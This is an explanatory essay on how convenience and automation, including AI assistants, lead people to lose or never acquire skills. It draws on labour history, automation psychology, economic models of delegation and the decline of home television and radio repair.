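# Learned deference to automation: how convenience shapes which skills people keep

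## The claim and the terms it uses

Learned deference is a habit of letting a device or service do or decide something because relying on it has usually been easy and has usually worked. People defer to a satnav for the route, a spelling checker for a letter, and a garage for an odd noise under the bonnet. Each of these jobs once took some skill from the person who now hands it over, and the question is what happens to that skill.

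A common view is that people take the easiest route that works, so when a new technology makes a skill optional, most people stop practising it. On this view, those who had the skill get worse at it, and those who come later never learn it. The usual historical examples are the decline of home repair, first of radios and televisions and then of cars. From these examples, many people predict that students and interns who use AI tools (chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models) will end up less able than people who learned without them.

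Researchers now make versions of this prediction. *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper on AI risks, warns that heavy reliance on AI assistants can cause people to lose both the ability to perform a skill without the assistant and the sense that the skill is worth mastering. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, says that AI speeds up senior engineers and coders but can harm junior workers, who benefit from working alongside experts. Direct evidence for these warnings is thin. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article on the subject and adds that nobody yet has direct causal evidence from clinical trainees. Much of the case therefore rests on evidence from older technologies and on how closely AI resembles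 them.

### Five links

The claim is really five claims in a row.

1. A cheaper route appears. Some device, service or tool does the task for less effort, time or money than doing it oneself.
2. People take it. Where the saving is mental, psychologists speak of cognitive offloading: using a tool or an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires.
3. Taking it becomes a habit. The person no longer weighs the choice each time, which is learned deference. Automation complacency often comes with it, meaning that people check an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant.
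4. The skill fades or never forms. Skill decay is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. Non-acquisition means never learning a skill, because a tool or service did the work that would have taught it.
5. The loss matters. The tool fails, or someone has to judge whether its output is right, and the person cannot cope. What counts here is unaided performance: how well a person does the task when the tool is taken away.

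The prediction depends on all five links. If, for illustration, each link held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold together in only about one case in three. So good evidence for one link, such as that people like convenience, supports the whole claim much less than it seems to.

The step from habit to lost skill is the hardest one to notice in oneself. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the skill.

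### One person, one generation, a whole society

People often confuse skill decay with non-acquisition. Suppose a man who grew up with a landline knew twenty telephone numbers by heart because he dialled them. He buys a mobile phone, taps names instead of digits, and ten years later can recall only two numbers. His skill has decayed. His daughter gets her first phone at eleven and never has a reason to memorise a friend's number. This is non-acquisition, because she never had the skill to lose. If the same happens to most people her age, a whole cohort grows up without the skill.

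A society's loss of a capability is a third case, and a much rarer one. It happens only when the people who have the capability are gone, along with the teachers, manuals, tools and parts that would let others relearn it. Even if nobody under thirty knew a phone number by heart, the numbers would still be stored in phones and on paper, and anyone could learn one in a few minutes. Many individuals can lose a skill without society losing it, as long as enough others keep it.

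"Deskilling" is used for all of these. In its broad sense, it means the removal of skill from a job, a person or a population after a change in technology or in how work is organised. A job can be deskilled without the worker losing any skill, as when a trained bookkeeper is moved to typing invoices but still knows how to keep the books. Medical educators use the word more narrowly. In a 2025 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin use "deskilling" only for the loss of skills already acquired. They call the failure to develop essential skills "never-skilling", which means the same as non-acquisition, and use "mis-skilling" for cases where a learner picks up errors from a faulty tool. They also say that offloading rote work can free a learner's working memory for harder tasks.

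How easily people notice a loss of skill depends on the kind of loss. *AI as Teammate* treats skill decay as the most visible kind and, in principle, the simplest to fix, because test scores fall and the remedy is to resume practice. People who never learned the skill have no earlier scores for comparison. Even decay is visible only if somebody tests for it, though. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) points out that professionals may not know how far their own skills have declined, and that working through an AI tool can feel like practice when it is not.

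That is why the useful studies test people without the tool, though even those results can be hard to interpret. In the best-known field study from medicine, experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts critics' objections that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study covered only nineteen doctors. The drop is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill.

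### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than these machines. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of exerting his mind. The modern debate about deskilling starts with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter, argued that employers take skill out of jobs on purpose.

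Braverman argues that a day's wage buys a person's capacity to work, not a fixed amount of work, and that workers who alone understand a job can set its pace. "Scientific management", developed by the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, was a response to this problem. Braverman reduces the system to three principles. Managers gather the knowledge of how the work is done, so that production no longer depends on the workers' craft. They take planning and judgement away from the people who do the work. Then they use their monopoly of knowledge to dictate each step. Wages also fall, because an employer can hire cheaper workers for a job once it has been split into simple parts.

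Managers can cause workers to lose skills even if the workers aren't lazy and don't agree to the change. The claim about learned deference instead concerns what users choose for themselves, as when car owners stopped changing their own oil without anyone telling them to. If managers cause the loss, people without managers should keep their skills, and the remedy is to change who controls the work. If convenience causes it, hobbyists, householders and students are also at risk.

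Braverman's own chapter on households complicates the contrast. American farms made almost all of the country's butter in 1879, under three-quarters of it in 1899 and little more than a fifth by 1939. He describes the same decline in home baking and preserving, and ends with "the atrophy of competence", a population that finds most things easier to hire out than to do itself. He blames the market, citing cheap factory goods, cramped cities and advertising that turned "homemade" into an insult. But the figures also reflect many families' decisions to buy butter. The car trade calls the two options in such a choice "do-it-yourself", when owners make the repairs, and "do-it-for-me", when they pay a shop.

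Critics argued that Braverman overemphasized deskilling and paid too little attention to reskilling, the learning of new skills that new work requires. The same objection applies to anyone who cites the decline of home repair as evidence that students' skills are declining.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator of an automated chemical plant mostly watches, and takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

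Monitoring does not maintain that skill. An experienced operator who changes a process by hand makes few moves and brings it smoothly to the new level, whereas a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly retrieve only what they use often. Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a source where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour.

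Bainbridge also saw that automated plants relied on skills the next generation would not have, because the first people to monitor the plants were former manual operators. She therefore suspected that the most successful systems, those that rarely need manual intervention, might need the greatest spending on training. Her paper bears mainly on the last two of the five links, and it explains how they work, where others had only expressed regret. Her expectation that physical skills would deteriorate has held up less well. In aviation, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact while weakening their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

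Braverman and Bainbridge mostly assume that people will work with the machine. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Victor Riley, of the engineering company Honeywell, asked when people choose to. They defined use as voluntarily turning automation on or off, and named three problems. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, commonly because it has raised too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people left running it.

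Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let her drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until she ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. So people do not always take the easier option, even when it is available. Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, workload and risk all influence the choice, and that individuals differ so much that prediction is difficult, which complicates any general claim about what people will do with AI.

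Braverman is also relevant to their category of abuse. An intern whose firm expects her to work at the speed of a chatbot has not freely chosen convenience, and her employer is partly responsible for any skill she fails to learn.

### When losing a skill costs nothing

Many skills can be lost without harm. The fullest recent statement of this objection is the blogger carlolc's *No, AI won't deskill students*, a response to the University of Chicago's decision to give all its students access to the AI model Claude. Carlolc writes that few adults can now do long division on paper with much confidence, and that nobody should mourn this because the need for it went away too. People put the effort into other things.

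From there, carlolc argues that if an AI tool is bad at a task, students who cannot catch its errors will get bad marks, which gives them a reason to learn, and that if the tool is good at the task, they no longer need the skill. When students do need a skill but discover this too late, carlolc blames universities that let fluent but empty work pass, as some did long before AI.

The argument is strong against blanket alarm but weaker where a tool is good most of the time. Bainbridge describes this case, in which a better system gives people less practice for the day it fails. The argument also assumes that a task's only value is its product. One reader replied to the post that a machine for lifting weights does not remove the benefit of lifting them yourself, and that essays may be similar. carlolc suggests that people can judge work they could not have produced, since good editors need not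 be novelists. That is true of editors, but they have spent years having their judgements corrected, and carlolc accepts that students who let a machine write would need something similar.

Carlolc would protect the early stages of learning and the skills people need without warning in emergencies. Those exceptions suggest testing any fading skill by asking whether anyone still needs it, who does, and how often.

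Long division by hand fails the first test of whether a skill is worth keeping. One or two telephone numbers are worth memorising, because almost anyone may lose a phone one night. Few people ever need to fly an aircraft by hand after the autopilot fails, and they rarely need to, but they must be able to do it at once, so airlines must deliberately keep them in practice. People keep the skills they use every day without deliberate practice. Losing a rarely needed skill is dangerous when there is no time to relearn it or hire someone who has it, and harmless otherwise.

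Doctors already have to make these choices. The physician who writes the newsletter samirgrovermd expects that trainees will never learn some manual procedures, thinks this is acceptable where a safe automated version exists, and asks which skills medicine must keep at a baseline level for safety. In the Communications of the ACM article, Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University would have the general public keep the ability to verify a calculation, write clearly and analyse information. People need these abilities to check a machine's output, which makes them harder to give up than long division.

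The test is hardest to apply to students, because any need for the skill is years away. A pilot's employer knows which emergencies to train for, but a teacher deciding whether a fifteen-year-old must learn to write an essay unaided has to guess what the student will be doing at thirty and what the tools will be able to do by then.

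## How effort, time and price decide who does a task

A student with an essay due on Friday has to decide whether to write it or let software do it. People keep or lose most skills through small decisions like this one. Psychologists have studied how effort affects these decisions, and economists have studied how time and money do.

### Effort

George Kingsley Zipf, a Harvard linguist best known for counting how often words occur, proposed in *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* (1949) that people try to minimise their work in everything they do. He meant the total work of solving both their immediate problems and their "probable future problems", as they themselves estimate them. Someone who spends a Saturday learning to mend a bicycle because they expect to ride it for twenty years is following the principle, and so is someone who never learns because they wrongly expect never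 to need to.

A claim this broad is hard to test, since almost any behaviour can be said to save some kind of work. Psychologists had good evidence for a narrower claim, that animals and people gradually learn to choose the less physically laborious of two actions that bring the same reward. The American psychologist Clark Hull called this the "law of less work" in 1943. Most researchers assumed that the same held for thinking. Kool, McGuire and colleagues tested that assumption directly in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010).

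In one experiment, 43 people chose between two decks of cards on a screen 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. Switching between the two rules takes more mental effort than repeating one. In one deck the colour matched the previous card's nine times in ten, and in the other only one time in ten, but the participants weren't told this. On average they took 68% of their cards from the easier deck, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

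The experimenters ruled out several reasons other than effort for preferring the easier deck. They told participants that the session would last an hour however fast they worked, so nobody could hope to leave early. Fourteen people made more mistakes on the easier deck, and they still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, and they chose the easier one 71% of the time.

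In one later experiment, researchers first measured how much switching rules slowed each of 19 people down. Those who were slowed more, and so were worse at the task, tended to avoid it more afterward (a correlation of 0.54). In another, people played a game they could win by either filling a board or clearing it, and sometimes the board suddenly changed so that the opposite goal became quicker. Unpaid players stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time after a change, but chose the slower goal 34% of the time at the start of a game. Among players paid one or ten cents per game, the gap nearly vanished (32% against 30%), so a small payment was enough to offset the effort of switching.

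When the researchers looked at each person separately, only seven of the 19 reliably favoured the easier option, and the other twelve showed no clear preference. The sessions were short, the participants came from a university community, and the study measured choices rather than what happens to a skill afterwards. People also seek out mental effort in crosswords and sudoku. Kool and colleagues reply that effort still counts against doing a puzzle, but the satisfaction outweighs it. That seems right, and it explains why hobbyists can keep doing a task long after it stops making economic sense.

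AI tools can save effort more reliably than they save time. In an experiment in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI assistance made people faster on only a few tasks, but they reported less mental effort on every task, by an average of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They also overestimated the time they had saved, perhaps because the tasks took less effort. People can therefore hand over a task because it feels easier while believing they did it for speed.

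Heavy users deliberately choose some of the tasks they delegate. In the interview study *Beyond Tools* (2025), a PhD student described ranking his tasks to decide which ones he could delegate completely, and he accepted worse results on the unimportant ones. Another participant let an AI model plan trips but insisted on choosing a laptop personally because of an interest in electronics.

### Time

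Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, argued that the full cost of an activity is the price of the goods it uses plus the value of the time it takes. He described a household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' time to produce things like meals and clean clothes. Milk from a shop, for example, costs the shop price plus the value of the time spent carrying it home, while delivered milk costs only the delivered price. Becker cited a study by the economist Margaret Reid, who found that families switched readily between the two as relative prices changed, and that better-off families leaned towards delivery.

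The result depends heavily on how much a person values an hour. Suppose mending a tap takes two hours and £15 of parts, and a plumber charges £45. For someone who earns £20 an hour and values free time at the same rate, doing the job costs £55 in parts and time, so hiring the plumber costs less. But people may value their free time well below their wage. Becker roughly estimated that commuters valued their time at about 40% of hourly earnings, though he was unsure whether errors in his assumptions had made the figure too low. At that rate the home repair costs £31 and is the better choice. If the same person loses their job, the value of their time falls further.

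Higher wages push people towards buying things ready-made. Becker's examples include a mother who takes a job and starts using pre-cooked food, and Americans who grill steaks because stews take too long. In his Nobel lecture, he added that time becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant, because economic growth cannot lengthen the day.

Technology can also move a task back into the home. Shaving customers was an important part of American barbers' business in the 1920s but a negligible part by the 1950s. Safety razors and electric razors had made it quicker for men to shave themselves than to travel to a shop and wait. Convenience therefore does not always take skills away from people at home. In Becker's terms, men chose the method with the lower full cost, which in this case was shaving themselves.

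### The rule and a worked example

Doing a task yourself makes sense only if the time, parts, effort and risk of failure, valued in money, add up to less than the cost of the alternative. The risk of failure is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what it would cost, so a one-in-ten chance of doing £100 of damage adds £10. The alternative also takes time and effort that are easy to overlook, such as finding a repairer, waiting, and checking the result. With an AI tool, much of the remaining effort goes into writing the prompt. Automation complacency leads people to underestimate the tool's total cost, because those who skip the checking also leave it out of the sum.

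A skilled person works faster, with less strain and fewer mistakes, and so has less reason to hand the task off. Doing the task also maintains the skill, so each decision to do it or hand it off affects how hard the task will be for that person next time.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *s* be a person's skill, between 0 and 1, and let doing the task cost them 10 − 6*s*. Each time they do it, they close a fifth of the gap to full skill, so *s* becomes *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). Each time they hand it over, they lose a tenth of their skill, so *s* becomes 0.9*s*.

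The person starts at *s* = 0.6, so doing the task costs them 6.4. They do it themselves while a service charges 7, then hand it over when the price falls to 6.

| Task after the price falls to 6 | Skill if they have handed over every task | Cost of doing it themselves | Skill if they have kept doing it | Cost of doing it themselves | Running total for those who kept doing it, compared with paying 6 |
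|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 6.40 | 0.600 | 6.40 | 0.40 worse |
| Second | 0.540 | 6.76 | 0.680 | 5.92 | 0.32 worse |
| Third | 0.486 | 7.08 | 0.744 | 5.54 | 0.14 better |

Now suppose the price goes back up to 7. If the person has handed over only one task, doing the next one themselves takes effort and time worth 6.76, so they take it up again. If they have handed over two, the effort and time are worth 7.08, so they keep paying. Their skill keeps shrinking, and after ten more tasks the figure would be nearly 9. A temporary price drop can therefore make someone lose a skill permanently, even if the price returns to the level at which they used to do the work themselves.

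Small differences at the start matter just as much. If the person had done the task once more before the price fell, their skill would have been 0.68 and their cost 5.92, so they would not have chosen the cheaper service.

The last three columns show what it would have taken to keep the skill. At a price of 6, someone who carries on doing the task is 0.4 worse off after the first task than if they had paid, and makes that up by the third. Someone who starts with no skill has to do the task fifteen times before they come out ahead of paying 6 each time. A fall in price can therefore stop newcomers from learning long before it persuades experts to give up, and people can fail to acquire a skill without anyone changing their habits.

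The example is simplified. People don't know their own costs that precisely, and repair prices tend to change over years, not from one job to the next. The result also depends on how fast the skill fades, which varies a lot between skills. If the skill did not fade, the person would resume the task as soon as the price recovered.

### What formal models add

Huang and Vishnoi (2026) modeled a similar feedback mathematically in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Their model tracks a learner's skill and the share of tasks the learner delegates to an AI system. Skill grows with practice and shrinks with delegation. The learner delegates more whenever the AI system's work is better than their own, and less whenever it is worse.

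If a rule fixes the share of tasks a learner delegates, skill settles at a single level. At the paper's default decay rate, a learner who always delegates half of the tasks ends up with a third of full skill. Learners who are free to adjust that share end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything, and two who start out almost alike can reach opposite outcomes. Beginners are most at risk, because at low skill even modest delegation pushes them towards having no skill. A more capable AI system widens the range of starting points from which learners end up unskilled.

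Huang and Vishnoi also show that learners who start out weaker than the AI system can do better with it at first but end up worse than if they had never had it. This result depends on an assumption in the main version of their model that the AI system stays at a fixed level short of perfection, while anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect. Unaided practice must then lead to better performance in the long run. Where most people would level off below the tool, or where the tool keeps improving, losing the skill may do little harm as long as the tool is available.

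*The enrichment paradox* (2026) contains a harsher model, in which the speed of learning depends on how much skill remains. As skill approaches zero, learning stops, and even removing the AI cannot bring the skill back. This is implausible for one person, because beginners regularly learn skills from scratch. But they learn from teachers and books, so the model better fits a society that has lost those too.

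### When handing a task over is a mistake

In the worked example, paying 6 can be sensible. Someone who expects to face the task only twice more would spend 0.32 extra by doing it themselves and would never recover it. If the price fell to 4, practice would never save anything, because even a person with full skill spends 4. Letting a skill fade is reasonable in such cases, and the decline of long division on paper is a fair example.

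A person may instead expect dozens more such tasks, know that practice would soon save more than it takes, and still hand the task over to avoid an extra 0.4 today. Next time the extra is 0.76, so putting off practice is even more tempting. This is a failure of self-control. Better information would not correct it, whereas it could correct an honest mistake about the future, such as assuming that the price will stay low.

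*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) analyses this kind of failure in people who use AI. It models a junior researcher who repeatedly chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long project with a larger but later reward. Skilled researchers always succeed. Unskilled ones succeed more often if they let an AI agent do the work, but they become skilled only by working without it.

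This differs from an ordinary investment problem because resisting temptation is itself unpleasant. Fudenberg and Levine measure that unpleasantness by taking the difference between the largest immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff of the option chosen, squaring it, and multiplying by a number for how hard the researcher finds self-control. An AI agent raises the largest immediate payoff available, so slow work becomes more unpleasant even for a researcher who never uses the agent.

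Suppose an unskilled researcher succeeds 30% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, success is worth 1 on the short project and 2 on the long one, and the self-control number is 1. Without AI, the short project is worth 0.30. The long one is worth 0.60 minus a temptation cost of 0.09 (0.3 squared), or 0.51, so the researcher picks the long project. If AI is available but the researcher declines to use it, the temptation cost is 0.25 on the short project and 0.64 on the long one. The short project is then worth 0.05 and the long one −0.04, so the researcher, still working alone, now prefers the short project.

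Fudenberg and Levine call this effect "reversal", and it requires a very patient researcher who turns down the AI to learn the skill. A less patient researcher with the same numbers lets the AI do the long project and never learns the skill ("blowing off"). If self-control is twice as hard, the impatient researcher gives up on the long project and uses AI for the short one ("discouragement").

The remaining effect is that AI instead leads some researchers to learn a skill they would otherwise have skipped. In the model, skilled people can always get a quick success and so face more temptation, which is why some researchers would rather stay unskilled. AI brings that temptation to the unskilled as well, so these researchers lose their reason to stay unskilled. Fudenberg and Levine call this "encouragement", although it leaves the researchers worse off than they would be without AI.

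They conclude that unrestricted early access to AI can weaken people's incentive to build skill, and suggest training rules and staged access. They do not object to AI use by people who already have the skill. They point out that in a model without self-control costs, having the option to use AI could not make the researcher worse off.

How far this applies to real workplaces depends mostly on the assumption that skilled people do better without AI than with it. Beane's observation that AI speeds up senior engineers counts against this assumption, and Fudenberg and Levine accept that AI can strengthen the incentive to learn where it strongly complements expertise. The reversal result is also fragile, because it disappears if the cost of resisting temptation rises linearly with the gap instead of with its square. The paper is pure theory, so it shows how these effects could arise but not how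 common they are.

Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, apply similar reasoning to a child who gives too much weight to the present. They distinguish uses of AI that leave the thinking to the child from uses that replace it. If temptation is the problem, a reward for effort should help, as a few cents did in the board game. In an experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an effort-based reward reduced how often people turned to an AI assistant.

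Rewards of that kind protect people from their own impatience. They help less when handing over the task is the right choice for the person making it but harms somebody else. Suppose that the person in the worked example has only two tasks left before retirement, but that an apprentice would have learned the job by watching. Paying 6 is correct for the retiring worker, but the calculation leaves out the apprentice's loss. Fudenberg and Levine contrast their model with two papers on losses of this kind. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar study how AI agents can erode knowledge that people produce collectively, and Ide studies how automating entry-level work can stop experienced workers from passing on what they know.

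Firms face the same problem with their own staff. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can leave a task to AI or keep a worker involved. Involvement is an investment that lowers output now and raises the worker's skill later. The worker learns most when the AI is useful but imperfect, because they can learn from it and still sometimes have to cope alone. But the worker can take that skill to another employer, and a firm that expects this has less reason to accept the lower output.

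## How home repair of electronics declined

Many owners of a 1950s radio or television could fix it without understanding how it worked, while few owners of a modern television would try. People often cite this change as a skill lost to convenience, although many households paid someone else for repairs even in the 1950s, and paid repair later declined along with home repair.

### Sets with valves

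Valves, which Americans call vacuum tubes, were glass devices that amplified and switched signals. They wore out much as light bulbs do, and they sat in sockets, so anyone could pull one out by hand. Television Digest's *Life Span of Picture Tubes-and Sets* (1955) reported a General Electric forecast that Americans would replace more than 150 million small valves in 1956. That was about four for each of the roughly 37.5 million televisions in use, though some probably went into radios.

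In *Can You Trust a Drug Store Tube Tester?*, published in the hobby magazine *Popular Electronics*, television repairman Margolis (1964) describes mending three motel sets on holiday with his eleven-year-old son, using the valve tester in the drugstore across the road. The first set had dark bars across the picture, which suggested a leak inside one of the valves that carried the picture signal. The boy pulled those valves, following a layout pasted on the back cover, and plugged each into the tester, and his father bought two replacements. The second set was dead because one failed valve had cut the current to all the others. They numbered its fifteen valves and their sockets, then tested the valves until they found the bad one. The third set needed five new valves.

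The tester mainly checked whether a valve still gave off electrons, and a faulty valve can pass that test. Margolis's rule was to trust the tester when it rejected a valve and doubt it when it approved one. Early Television's *Drug Store Tube Tester* records a common rumour that the testers were rigged to fail good valves, and adds that repair shops may have spread it.

These home repairs required little knowledge of electronic theory. The editor of RF Cafe, the website that reprints Margolis's article, remembers a father who knew nothing about electronics but carried every valve in the set to the corner shop in a paper bag, and seldom had to call a repairman. In *TV Repair Manual*, Campbell (1957) made the sales claim that readers could fix two-thirds of all faults without a soldering iron or a circuit diagram, and the book's cover raised the figure to 75%.

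For harder faults, professionals and keen amateurs had good documentation. According to Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, many sets came with a circuit diagram inside the cabinet. The publisher Rider issued up to 2,000 pages of service data a year, and the Sams Photofact folders explained how to take a set apart and showed what its signals should look like.

A 1957 cover story in Time already treated home repair of electronics as a lost skill. It said a handy householder could once keep his own radio working, "but no more", because televisions had grown too complicated. Time put the previous year's bill for television repairs at nearly $2 billion, more than the value of all new sets sold. That is roughly $50 for every set in use. Repairmen said about 30% of service calls were a nuisance, such as one for a New Orleans freezer that turned out to be unplugged. Many people called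 for help without first looking at the problem, though looking would often have been enough.

### Transistors and integrated circuits

Transistors replaced valves during the 1960s and 1970s. They have no heater to burn out and last much longer, but manufacturers usually soldered them in place. In *Mac's Service Shop* (1969), an Electronics World column about a fictional repair shop, the owner calls a transistor socket a "rare and pleasant surprise". Another character wants manufacturers to add labelled test points, for about 50 cents a set, and sockets, for a few dollars more.

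After transistors replaced vacuum tubes, owners could no longer pull out suspect tubes and take them to the drugstore for testing. Finding a bad transistor took a meter, a circuit diagram and some idea of what the readings should be, and replacing it took a soldering iron. Owners could still make the simplest repairs, and according to Hackaday, a surprising number of service calls were for a frayed power cord, a dirty tuner or an aerial wire that animals had chewed. Hobbyists who could solder also managed well for a while, because RCA and Motorola sold general-purpose replacement transistors, and distributors published books showing which substitute fitted which set.

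Integrated circuits put many transistors into one package. A fault in any of them meant replacing the whole chip, and if the manufacturer had designed that chip for its own sets, other suppliers might not stock it. Parts also shrank. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics said in its 2008–09 careers handbook entry on *Electronic Home Entertainment Equipment Installers and Repairers* that miniaturisation had made repair significantly more difficult. Components that had once plugged into slots now sat on the surface of the circuit board, and replacing them required more precise soldering.

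### Cheap sets

Prices fell over the same decades. In 1958, Television Digest examined the Japanese radios that were beginning to worry American manufacturers. The United States had imported 368,040 of them in 1956, at an average factory price of about $7, and about 640,000 in 1957. Import duty and dealers' profits added to the price, but $7 was also the most that Better Business Bureaus considered normal as a basic charge for a repairman's visit, according to Time.

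Televisions took longer to reach that point. The table converts three old repair charges, excluding parts, into 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index. It compares them with the price of a new 50-inch television, which *What TV Repairs Should Cost* (Shawkey, 2025) put at $216.

| Repair | Charge then | Share of the price of a new set then | Charge in 2025 dollars | Share of a $216 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
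| Basic house call, 1957 | $4–$7 | 2–5% | $46–$80 | 21–37% |
| Colour set repaired in the shop, California, 1966 | $47.50 | 10% | about $470 | about 220% |
| One-hour service call, 1980 | $30 | 8% | about $117 | 54% |

The charges come from Time, the trade magazine Electronic Service Dealer (1966) and Hackaday, in that order. The old prices for sets are approximate. The 1957 price of $150 to $200 is based on General Electric's figures, in which the average picture-tube replacement cost $50, a quarter to a third of the price of a new set.

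In 1957 a repairman's visit cost a few per cent of the price of a television. It would now cost a fifth to a third of the price, before he had fixed anything. A full shop repair at 1966 rates would cost more than two new sets. Dan Resinger, who has owned a repair shop in Sharon, Pennsylvania, since 1984, told the Ohio paper Business Journal Daily that customers are unlikely to go ahead once a repair approaches half the price of a new set. Doing the work at home doesn't always save money. A technician at another shop had recently replaced a display that cost more than the entire television, so an owner doing the same job would have lost money on the part alone.

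The number of electronics service centres in the United States fell by 55%, from more than 20,000 in 1992 to nearly 9,000 in 2002, according to figures from the Professional Service Association, a trade body, in the St. Petersburg Times' *Disposable mentality hurts fix-it businesses*. Appliance centres fell by nearly a third, from 18,546 to 12,647. TV Technology's *Electronics Repairmen Disappearing* describes the electronics figures as a count of shops listed in the Yellow Pages, so they measure businesses that advertised, not the number of repairs.

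Steve Ramsey, a repairer in Florida, told the St. Petersburg Times that he had once employed five technicians who fixed nearly 60 televisions a week. By the time of the article, he saw five or six a week. Although he repaired electronics for a living, he never learned to fix DVD players, because they became cheap so quickly that he didn't need to.

Job counts do not show a steady decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer surveys found 32,210 people installing and repairing home entertainment equipment in May 2004 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*) and 35,360 a year later (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*). The bureau's handbook gave 40,000 for 2006, and its later *Home Entertainment Equipment Installers and Repairers* gave 36,800 for 2010.

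The mismatch has several causes. The job counts start two years after the shop counts end, and the surveys leave out the self-employed, who made up about 12% of the 2006 figure. Without them, the 2006 figure is about 35,000, almost the same as in 2005. Above all, the occupation includes installers. Building equipment contractors, who mostly install, employed 2,360 of these workers in 2004 and 4,600 a year later, an increase that accounts for about 70% of that year's growth. Fewer than one in five people in the occupation worked in electronic repair shops. Sampling error of around 4% in each survey could also explain part of the rise. A firm can also stay busy while repair shrinks. George Calugar, who has a shop in Warren, Ohio, told Business Journal Daily that he was busier than ever, but much of the work was putting up aerials and doing repairs that warranty insurers paid for.

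### Sealed devices and paired parts

Phone owners can often diagnose a fault at a glance, such as a cracked screen or a battery that dies by lunchtime, but fixing it is harder. Manufacturers glue cases shut, and some use parts pairing, in which software ties a component to one device and disables features or shows warnings if someone installs a different one. iFixit's *Double Trouble for Repair Monopolies* describes how replacing an iPhone screen at home used to disable functions such as automatic brightness, even though the new screen worked.

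Determined hobbyists still repair televisions. When a set turns on briefly and shuts off, one reader of the Hackaday article checks the power supply first and often finds a leaking capacitor or burnt resistor that is easy to spot without a diagram. Another said that most repairs today involve replacing failed capacitors or the LEDs that light the screen. These repairs require a soldering iron and the confidence to open the case, which is more than Campbell asked of the public in 1957.

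### How many households ever repaired their own sets

There is little evidence of how many families did their own repairs. The pollster Elmo Roper surveyed about 5,000 families for RCA in 1955, and *A Tribute to the TV Serviceman*, in RCA's own magazine, Radio Age, reported that 87% were satisfied with what repairmen charged and that technicians answered 79% of calls within three days. It gave no figure for this. The drugstore testers show that some owners did their own repairs, since shops would hardly have kept the machines otherwise, and the $2 billion repair bill shows that many did not, but neither can be turned into a percentage.

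Nobody can say how far home repair fell, because there is no starting figure. Shop closures measure only paid repair, and home repair could in principle have grown as the shops closed, if owners who could no longer find a repairman did the work themselves. The evidence for a decline in home skill is instead the change in what repairs required. That is good evidence of a decline in the simple skill of finding and swapping a worn part, but weaker evidence of a decline in repair with a soldering iron, which only a minority may ever have practiced.

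### Why repair declined

Paid repair collapsed along with home repair, as owners eventually bought new sets instead. Learned deference to repairmen therefore cannot be the main cause of the decline, because it should have made paid repair prosper. Some deference did exist, since people called repairmen about unplugged freezers.

The price of repair relative to replacement explains the joint fall much better. Owners were already weighing the two in the valve era. General Electric's surveys suggested that the average owner paid for one new picture tube and scrapped the set when it needed a second, at about eight years old. Watches are a useful comparison because cheap and expensive ones need similar repair skills. The St. Petersburg Times reported that a $30 watch was not worth a $45 repair, yet sales of expensive watches had created work for about 100 new repairers a year, twice as many as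 American schools were training. The bureau expected slow growth in electronics repair because "it often is cheaper to replace equipment than to repair it".

Better reliability also matters, and the bureau cites it alongside price. Owners who had to replace several valves a year got regular practice that they wouldn't get from a set that runs for ten years without repair. People can therefore fail to learn a skill without ever choosing convenience, because they rarely need to practise it.

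Design that shuts owners out is the easiest cause to blame, and Ramsey said manufacturers wanted people to replace things. Time magazine reported the same problem in 1957, in toasters riveted all the way round that cost $2.50 in labour just to open. Soldered and surface-mounted parts made repairs require more skill. But parts pairing cannot explain the closures of 1992 to 2002, which came before smartphones were common. Cost and design also overlap as causes, since soldering a part in place makes a set both cheaper to build and harder to mend.

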